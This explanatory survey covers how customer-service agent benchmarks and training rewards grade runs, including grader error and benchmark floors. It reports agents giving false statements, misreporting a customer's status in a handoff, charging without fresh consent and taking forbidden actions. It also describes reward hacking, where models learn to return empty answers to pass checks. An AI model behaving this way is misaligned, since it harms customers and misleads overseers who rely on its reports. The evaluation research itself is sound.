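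Kimi told another customer that a flight left at 5 PM when the tool had returned 23:00 (11 PM). The customer had also asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. When the tool rejected the certificate, Kimi switched to his gift card without asking him. The reference happened to use the gift card too.

Refusal tasks produced other cases. A customer with regular status told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as regular, but then transferred her to a human colleague and wrote in the summary that she was a Gold member. The colleague might have paid her compensation because of this. In another task, a customer wanted to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York. Kimi opened three of his five bookings, mistook a flight from Newark to Orlando for the right one, and transferred him to a human. It never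 opened the correct booking, but it passed because it had changed nothing.

The models tended to fail in different ways on the airline tasks. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that broke the policy (35 percent of its violations). Kimi most often made false or unsupported statements about the policy (48 percent), such as inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral most often got facts wrong (28 percent), including prices and a flight number that no tool had returned.

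### How reliable is the judge?

Cao and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. People checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments and confirmed 89 percent. A program compared 238 findings of unnecessary or forbidden calls with the reference actions, and supported about 90 percent of them because the agent had made calls missing from the reference. This is weaker evidence, since a call missing from the reference can still be harmless. Finally, the researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 94 to 95 percent for each model.

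The last review covers only runs that the judge flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs. If it misreads a rule when acting as the agent, it may misread the same rule when judging and miss the violation. GPT-5's corrupt share would then be too low and its lead over the other models too large.

The human reviewers made mistakes too. In two runs of the same task, the agent tells a customer that she can't add insurance after booking. The paper treats this as correct in GPT-5's run and as a false statement in Mistral's. In the $209 case, the paper counts Mistral's original price of $131 as invented because the customer's record shows a payment of $161. But the new fare was $340, and $340 minus the $209 charge is $131, so the agent may have had the right fare. Neither mistake changes a verdict, because both Mistral runs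 had other violations.

Some findings also depend on how one reads the policy. The paper faults Kimi because it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed and didn't mention that upgrading to another cabin would make a change possible. Claude Opus 4.5 used that same route in the tasks it failed, and was marked wrong because the route didn't match the benchmark's reference. The judge also receives the task's ground truth, so a faulty reference can lead it to a wrong verdict. Some apparent broken promises occurred only because the simulated user ended the conversation before the agent could act.

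Finally, the formula gives every violation the same weight. A run fails for leaving out an exception to a rule, just as it does for charging three times the agreed price. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk. Without such weights, the corrupt share measures how many successes had at least one flaw, but not how many would have harmed a customer.

### Required and forbidden events

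A benchmark can include parts of the process in its ground truth instead of having a judge look for violations afterward. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024), an early benchmark from Apple with 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools, does this. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some also have minefields, which are events that must not happen.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

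1. The setting for cellular service changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The database then contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The grader compares the turns of the conversation with the milestones and gives each match a similarity between 0 and 1. It then picks the assignment of turns to milestones with the highest average similarity that respects the required order. Extra steps don't count against the agent, so it can try to send the message, get an error, switch on the service and try again. If the agent triggers a minefield, its score for the whole scenario is zero.

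Minefields mostly test whether an agent recognizes that it lacks a tool it needs. For example, a user asks how long it is until a certain date, but the agent cannot look up the current time. Any call to the time-difference tool must then contain an invented value, so that call is a minefield. GPT-4 made the call with an invented time and scored zero.

GPT-4o had the highest average score, 73.0 out of 100, but scored 42.0 on the scenarios with a missing tool. Mistral-7B, a small open model with an overall average of 29.8, scored 76.8 on those scenarios. Lu and colleagues call this a side effect, since a model that rarely calls tools also rarely makes a forbidden call. τ-bench's refusal tasks reward inactivity in the same way.

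ToolSandbox doesn't cover mandatory confirmation or authentication, so it wouldn't catch the unconfirmed return that Yao and colleagues describe. Lu and colleagues also found milestones laborious to write, because whoever writes them has to know the tools well and revise each set many times.

### Conditions that must hold throughout the run

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, focus on rules whose violation the agent can't repair later. Their 50 tasks adapt workflows from a large payments company, and the agent works with 789 documents and 601 business tools. A run succeeds only if

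G ∧ P ∧ F,

where G means that the agent achieved the goals, P that it met the requirements on the process, and F that it left protected objects alone and caused no forbidden side effects. A program checks all three from account states, ledgers, receipts and the history of events, without a language-model judge.

In one task, the customer must pay an accountant $60 at once and another $40 within two minutes, and always keep at least $20 in the account. One agent proceeded like this:

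| Step | Balance |
|---|---|
| Start | $60.00 |
| Pays the accountant $60 | $0.00 |
| Receives a refund of $18.66 | $18.66 |
| Posts a correction of $50 | $68.66 |
| Pays the accountant $40 | $28.66 |

The accountant has the money and the final balance is above $20, so the run passes an end-state check. It fails the process check because the balance fell to zero along the way.

The benchmark can also check consent with a program, because the simulated user approves payments by calling a tool instead of just saying yes. The system records each approval with its terms, and the agent needs a new approval if the terms change. Under this design, the customer's consent to a $69 upgrade would not have covered a $209 charge.

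| Model | Goals | Process | Protected objects | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | 85.3% | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5 had one run per task and the other models had three. The extra checks change little for the strongest models. Qwen3.8-27B loses the most and falls behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because 14 of its 63 runs that reached the goals were invalid. The columns need to be read together, since Qwen3.5-9B, in the last row, left protected objects alone in 89 percent of its runs but never completed a task.

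On BizAgentBench, 22 percent of the runs in which Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal were invalid, as were about 5 percent of GPT-6 Sol's. Both figures are far below the shares of corrupt successes on τ-bench. Newer models may behave better, but the two studies also check for different things. BizAgentBench checks approvals, balances and records, but not whether the agent told the customer the truth. Cao and colleagues counted false statements about rules or data, which made up 35 percent of GPT-5's violations in the airline runs they examined, 55 percent of Mistral's and 65 percent of Kimi's. The share of corrupt successes therefore depends on which checks are used as well as on the agent.

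### Evidence before action

*From Evidence to Action* presents a third design, SafeActBench, which targets correct end states reached by luck. Its tests of investigated non-action require an agent to look up the facts before it declines to act. Most of its 656 cases require the agent to act, and they apply the same principle. An action is supported only if the agent has already established every fact the action depends on.

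Suppose a customer was charged twice and wants a refund of the second charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent must establish that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and find out how much it was. Reading the amount from the first charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts are equal, because the evidence has to concern the charge that the agent refunds. If the agent then has to notify the customer, it must use the reference number that the refund returned. A program checks all this from the tool calls and their results.

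Ten combinations of model and agent software succeeded on 37.7 to 67.2 percent of all cases. In single-action cases, the agents that acted did so too early in 37 to 67 percent of runs. When they gathered all the evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93 percent of runs, and the tenth in 83 percent. The agents mainly had trouble knowing when they had enough evidence, rather than carrying out the action.

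An agent that acts early and passes a task by luck may well act without support when the facts are missing. To test whether acting early is harmless when the action turns out to be right, the researchers removed a decisive record from 43 of the single-action cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents acted less often, but they still acted in about half of the runs (46.5 to 53.5 percent). In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting.

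### When process checks fail good runs

Process checks can bring back the rigidity that Anthropic's engineers warn against. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to evaluating coding agents, contains the same warning.

In ToolSandbox's text-message scenario, an agent that found the friend's number in an old message instead of the contacts would miss a milestone and lose points, although the right person got the right message. SafeActBench avoids some of this problem by requiring facts instead of particular calls, but its checking program still rejected four valid routes in an early test. Two involved a different way to retrieve a record, one used an equivalent fact from another tool, and one combined several observations. The researchers traced all four to faulty handling of dates and corrected it before the main evaluation. In a later audit of 300 checkpoints, the program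 wrongly accepted 3 of 150 actions and wrongly rejected 2 of 150.

Experts can also disagree about what an agent needs to know. When two annotators independently reviewed 120 SafeActBench cases, they agreed 93 percent of the time on whether a requirement was necessary and 87 percent of the time on whether the agent had met it. Each case has several requirements, so even a low disagreement rate can affect many verdicts.

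A check can apply a sensible rule too literally. One task used to test PolicyGuard required the customer's consent, and the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead". The reviewing model blocked the change because the reply wasn't just the word "yes". The agent passed one of four trials with this safeguard and all four without it. A grader that made the same mistake would fail agents that had acted correctly.

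Rejected attempts are harder to judge. In one BizAgentBench run, an agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The tool refused, the customer then approved, and the agent completed the task. No money moved without permission, but the run fails the process check. Eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 invalid runs involved such attempts, and forgiving them would raise its score from 32.7 percent to as much as 38 percent. A company whose tools always block unapproved payments might reasonably forgive these attempts, but they are failures if the company relies on the agent to ask first.

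### Rules that the policy itself states

Process checks don't have to reject valid routes. Let V be the set of all runs that reach an acceptable outcome and obey the policy, and let C be the set of runs that a process check accepts. The check fails no good run if

V ⊆ C.

A list of the annotator's own steps usually violates this condition, because V contains other routes. A rule stated in the policy always satisfies it, because V excludes any run that breaks the rule. For example, the kettle shop's agent needs Dana's consent however it finds her order, so a grader can require that consent without ruling out any valid route. The grader shouldn't require a particular tool for finding the order, because the policy doesn't specify one.

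The reserve in BizAgentBench makes a good check because it accepts any sequence of payments that keeps $20 in the account at all times, as the customer asked. Zhao and colleagues tested their checks on valid alternative routes as well as on deliberate violations, which guards against a check that is stricter than its rule.

The rules can come from the agent's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses AI to extract rules from an agent's prompt and then checks complete runs against them. The extraction can go wrong, so somebody should compare the rules with the prompt before they affect a score.

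Some rules apply to the whole run rather than to a single step. Suppose the shop lets an agent refund up to $50 per customer without a manager's approval, and the agent gives one customer two refunds of $30. A check that looks at each refund alone passes both, although they total $60. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem for authority limits, review requirements and similar rules, and argues that a check needs access to the complete history.

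Other requirements are only implied. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days but doesn't tell the agent to look up the delivery date. The designer can require the agent to establish the date from any reliable source, as SafeActBench does, or keep the database check and vary the facts between versions of the task. If Dana's kettle arrived 45 days ago in three of ten versions, an agent that never looks at the date will wrongly refund it in those three.

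The same method can expose missing consent and skipped identity checks. In one version, Dana decides to keep the kettle when she hears that she would get only $36, so an agent that doesn't ask makes a refund she didn't want. In another, the caller isn't Dana, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that skips these steps can still pass the easy versions, but failing the others lowers its overall score. An agent can also make false statements, or do harm and later undo it, and leave the database correct in every version. The grader has to look for these problems in the messages and the event history.

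## How does the choice of ground truth change what a score means?

A customer, Tom, asks an airline to cancel his flight. He booked it 13 days ago without insurance, and the policy allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking or under insurance. The agent should leave the booking alone and tell him why. Here are five possible runs:

- Correct refusal: the agent looks up the booking and explains that it is too old to cancel and has no insurance.
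- Silence: the agent makes no tool calls and sends empty replies.
- Forbidden cancellation: the agent looks up the booking, cancels it and tells Tom so.
- Reversed cancellation: the agent looks up the booking, cancels it, notices the rule, restores every detail and then gives Tom the correct reason.
- False reason: the agent looks up the booking, changes nothing and tells Tom that his flight has already left.

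Five checks could grade these runs. The full-identity check compares the whole database with its starting state. The assertion tests whether Tom's booking is active. The answer check requires the reply to mention both the booking's age and the missing insurance. The reference contains one action, the look-up, which τ²-bench's matching rule requires to occur somewhere in the run. The process rule requires the look-up and forbids any attempt to cancel.

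| Run | Full identity | Assertion | Answer check | Reference actions | Process rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Silence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Forbidden cancellation | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Reversed cancellation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| False reason | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

An agent that behaved in these five ways equally often would score 80 percent under three of the checks and 40 percent under the other two, even though it handled only one run in five properly. No single check separates the correct refusal from the other four behaviors, but the answer check and the process rule together do.

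Full identity measures whether the agent leaves the airline's records as they should be, regardless of what it understood or said. The assertion measures this for only one booking, so it would miss a side effect elsewhere, such as an unauthorized certificate. The answer check measures whether the agent can find the relevant facts and explain them. Matching the reference actions measures only whether the agent can find the right record. A run that includes the forbidden cancellation still passes, because extra calls don't count against it. The process rule measures whether the agent gathers evidence and stays within its authority throughout the run.

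Whether the reversed cancellation should fail depends on what the score is for. In a simulator, nothing happens between the cancellation and its reversal, but a real airline might sell the seat in the meantime.

### How grading errors distort comparisons

Grading errors also change what a difference between two scores means. If an agent's true success rate is p, and the grader passes a share a of bad runs and fails a share b of good ones, the observed score can be written as

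a + (1 − a − b)p.

Suppose a grader passes a fraction a of failed runs and fails a fraction b of successful ones. If these rates are the same for two agents, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.10, agents that actually succeed in 80 and 60 percent of runs score 75 and 60, so a gap of 20 points becomes 15. A tester would need nearly twice as many runs to establish the difference with the same confidence.

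Gupta and Joshi (2026) discuss the same factor in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 0.90. A language model used as the grader rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 0.50. With that grader, the measured gap between any two models would be about half the true gap.

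A wrong reference often affects two agents differently, because it fails agents that follow the policy and passes those that repeat the annotator's mistake. Suppose the better agent succeeds on 80 percent of its runs, and the grader fails 30 percent of those and passes 10 percent of the rest. That agent scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, slightly below the weaker agent's 0.60. A similar effect may explain why GPT-5 came last of three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones.

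Repeated runs help to separate random errors from faults in the tasks. In this table, each error affects 5 percent of runs or 5 percent of tasks:

| Grading error | Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails good runs at random | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Wrong reference in some tasks | Perfect | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Passes bad runs at random | Always wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
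| Some tasks accept any run | Always wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Random false passes almost disappear when an agent has to pass the same task twice. Faults in the tasks raise or lower the score by the same amount for every k, so requiring the agent to pass all k attempts (pass^k) doesn't remove their effect.

### Reading a score between a floor and a ceiling

For τ-bench's original airline tasks, published audits give estimates for both ends of the useful scale. An agent that does nothing scores 38 percent, as Zhu and colleagues found, and Cuadron and colleagues put the ceiling at roughly 70 percent. Neither paper combines the two figures, so the following calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes that the ceiling is exact and that a competent agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. The useful range is then 32 points wide, and a score of S percent lies

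(S − 38) / (70 − 38)

of the way up.

The best result on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is 56 percent, which happens to be 56 percent of the way from floor to ceiling. GPT-5's better result is 48 percent, which is only 31 percent of the way up. The 8-point difference therefore covers a quarter of the useful range, but it could easily be due to chance, because each result comes from one run of 50 tasks and has a standard error of about 7 points.

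The second assumption isn't quite right, because the floor and the ceiling overlap. In four tasks, the original reference makes no change to the database, but Cuadron and colleagues' correction does. In one of these, the customer wants to move a trip to other dates and has named a card for the extra cost. Silence passes this task, while an agent that makes the change fails. If all four are among the 19 tasks that silence passes and the roughly 15 that are out of reach for a correct agent, the 50 tasks divide like this:

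| Number of tasks | Do-nothing agent | Agent that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | Fails | Passes |
| 11 | Fails | Fails |

(One of the four corrections is the disputed cancellation that the airline supposedly approved by phone.)

Only 20 tasks reward an agent for doing the work correctly. A score of 56 percent means 28 passes. These could include all 20 of those tasks, or only 9 of them plus 19 tasks that an agent would also pass by staying silent.

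The shop tasks are less of a problem. Their floor is 6 percent and their ceiling is about 92 percent, so the useful range is about 86 points.

### Scores cover only the tasks that somebody wrote

Even with a perfect grader, a score covers only tasks that have a reference, and it depends on the mix of those tasks. Suppose an agent correctly handles 90 percent of requests that call for a refusal and 40 percent of other requests. If 38 percent of the tasks call for a refusal, as in the airline set, the agent scores 59 percent. At an airline where only 5 percent of requests call for one, it would succeed 42.5 percent of the time.

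The tasks in a benchmark can also be too similar to one another. *A Matter of TASTE*, a study published in May 2026, describes each task by the ordered list of tools in its reference solution. The 50 airline tasks have only 30 different lists, with an average of fewer than three calls. Task authors usually invent a customer's story first and then work out the calls, so they cover only the combinations that their stories happen to need. TASTE, the method proposed in the study, starts with the calls:

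1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool according to the two before it. A language model judges whether a realistic request could lead to the sequence, and these verdicts update the probabilities. For the airline, this raised the share of plausible sequences to 86.7 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for tools picked at random.
2. The trained model generates 2,000 sequences for each domain. A clustering program groups similar ones and selects a central sequence from each group.
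3. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each selected sequence. The reference calls must run without errors. An agent that receives those calls in scrambled order, with some details missing, must also be able to solve the task.
4. Another language model makes the task harder without changing the reference calls. It may have the customer withhold information or make false claims, and it adds misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

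In one airline task, Liam Cohen wants to move a delayed flight and receive a $50 certificate. In the basic version, he supplies his reservation numbers and asks for one step at a time. In the harder version, the agent has to find the reservations itself, and Liam insists on paying with a card that isn't on file. He also demands $150, but he still receives $50 in the reference.

The resulting benchmark, τ^c-Bench, has 278 tasks in τ²-bench's three domains and cost $725 to generate. In the airline domain, the number of different pairs of consecutive tools rose from 20 to 133. Success rates fell for every model there, although by very different amounts. These are the airline results with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer:

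| Agent | Corrected τ²-bench | τ^c-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Gemini 3 Flash drops from joint first to fourth. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, however, it falls only from 0.82 to 0.56 and remains the best of the five agents tested, so the ranking also depends on the simulated user. (The paper's abstract gives the model's lowest new score as 0.28, but that is a pass^3. Its lowest success rate is 0.34.)

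The new tasks use unfamiliar combinations of tools, but they are also longer and have more difficult customers, and any of these differences could explain the lower scores. A smaller experiment on AppWorld suggests that the added difficulty matters more than the unfamiliar combinations. Four agents completed 84 to 86 percent of the basic tasks that TASTE generated, but only 50 to 60 percent of the harder versions. On a sample of 24 original AppWorld tasks, three of the agents scored 75 to 87.5 percent, so the new combinations alone didn't make the tasks harder for them.

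The generated references seem fairly sound. To test the solving agent from step 3, the researchers gave it τ²-bench tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had either corrected or left alone. The agent accepted none of the 8 faulty airline tasks and, judging by the reported precision, about 2 of the 9 faulty shop tasks. It also rejected a quarter of the valid airline tasks, so the method may leave out some hard but fair ones. The researchers checked by hand the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid.

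A benchmark can cover more tool sequences without covering more of the policy. For example, a cancellation within 24 hours and a cancellation under insurance can use the same calls, but the agent has to apply a different rule to each.

### When the check becomes a training reward

Developers also use end-state checks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, gives attempt i the weight

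A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task.

If the reference is wrong, this can teach the model the annotator's mistake. One example is the shop task whose reference exchanges an item for itself. If seven of eight attempts correctly choose a cheaper version and one repeats the mistake, that one gets a weight of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct, they all get zero reward, and the model learns nothing from the task.

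Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more in training than how often it occurs. In one experiment, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40 percent of mathematics questions still reached 72.0 percent on a test, compared with 75.9 percent after training with clean rewards. Random errors can partly cancel out over many training steps, although another model's training collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were reversed. A benchmark with a grader that made errors at the 40 percent rate would multiply the gap between two agents' scores by 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, shrinking a 20-point gap to 4.

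A false pass is more dangerous when the model being trained can learn to trigger it. When a language model judged answers to mathematics problems as simply right or wrong, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model being trained learned to return empty answers. τ-bench's refusal tasks also reward empty replies.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained three Qwen3 models on τ-bench's own 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They rewarded an attempt only if the final database was correct, and dropped the check for required information because it had kept the models from learning to use the tools. As a result, a silent agent would earn full reward on at least 20 of the airline tasks, including one that had previously required some text in the reply.

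Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward for the outcome limits reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task. Such a reward gives no credit for correctly formatted calls alone, but a model can still earn it by staying silent. Before reinforcement learning, their largest model passed 36 percent of the airline tasks, while staying silent would have passed at least 40 percent. Even so, the models don't seem to have become silent, since their conversations grew longer at first and then settled at an average of 21 to 23 turns. Training can reinforce silence only if a model tries it, and these models had started with about 2,000 examples of agents doing the work.

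The training raised scores much more on the tasks it used than on telecom, which it didn't include:

| Qwen3-32B | Shop (τ-bench) | Airline (τ-bench) | Telecom (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.6% | 18.5% | 24.8% |
| After learning from examples | 58.9% | 36.0% | 19.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 46.5% | 28.3% |

The shop and airline scores now partly measure how well the model learned these particular tasks and their references, including the faulty ones. The telecom score is better evidence of general skill, and it rose by only 3.5 points overall.

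Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, avoided training on the test tasks. They had language models create 1,000 simulated businesses, each with a database, tools, tasks and checking code, and trained on about half of them. They also compared three kinds of reward. The table gives success rates on the corrected τ²-bench for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

| Reward used in training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
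|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.8% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| A judge reads the transcript | 15.7% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Code compares the databases and checks the answer | 14.9% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| A judge reads the transcript and the code's findings | 22.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

Training with the code check alone left two of the three models worse than before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to faults in the simulated businesses, which can make the code fail good runs. When they had two language models review 100 of the businesses, each found bugs in at least 74. A judge that sees the whole run can sometimes recognize such a fault. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the combined reward gave a little credit for partly finished tasks and the code alone gave none. It is also stronger evidence about automatically written checks than about references that people have reviewed.

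The training tasks contained no refusals, and a separate penalty for badly formatted tool calls also discouraged the models from declining to use a tool. On the Berkeley leaderboard's hallucination tests, the 8B model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 percent, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues think the penalty probably caused the drop. Adding refusal tasks could let the models practice declining, but a reward that checks only the database would also reward them for giving no response at all.
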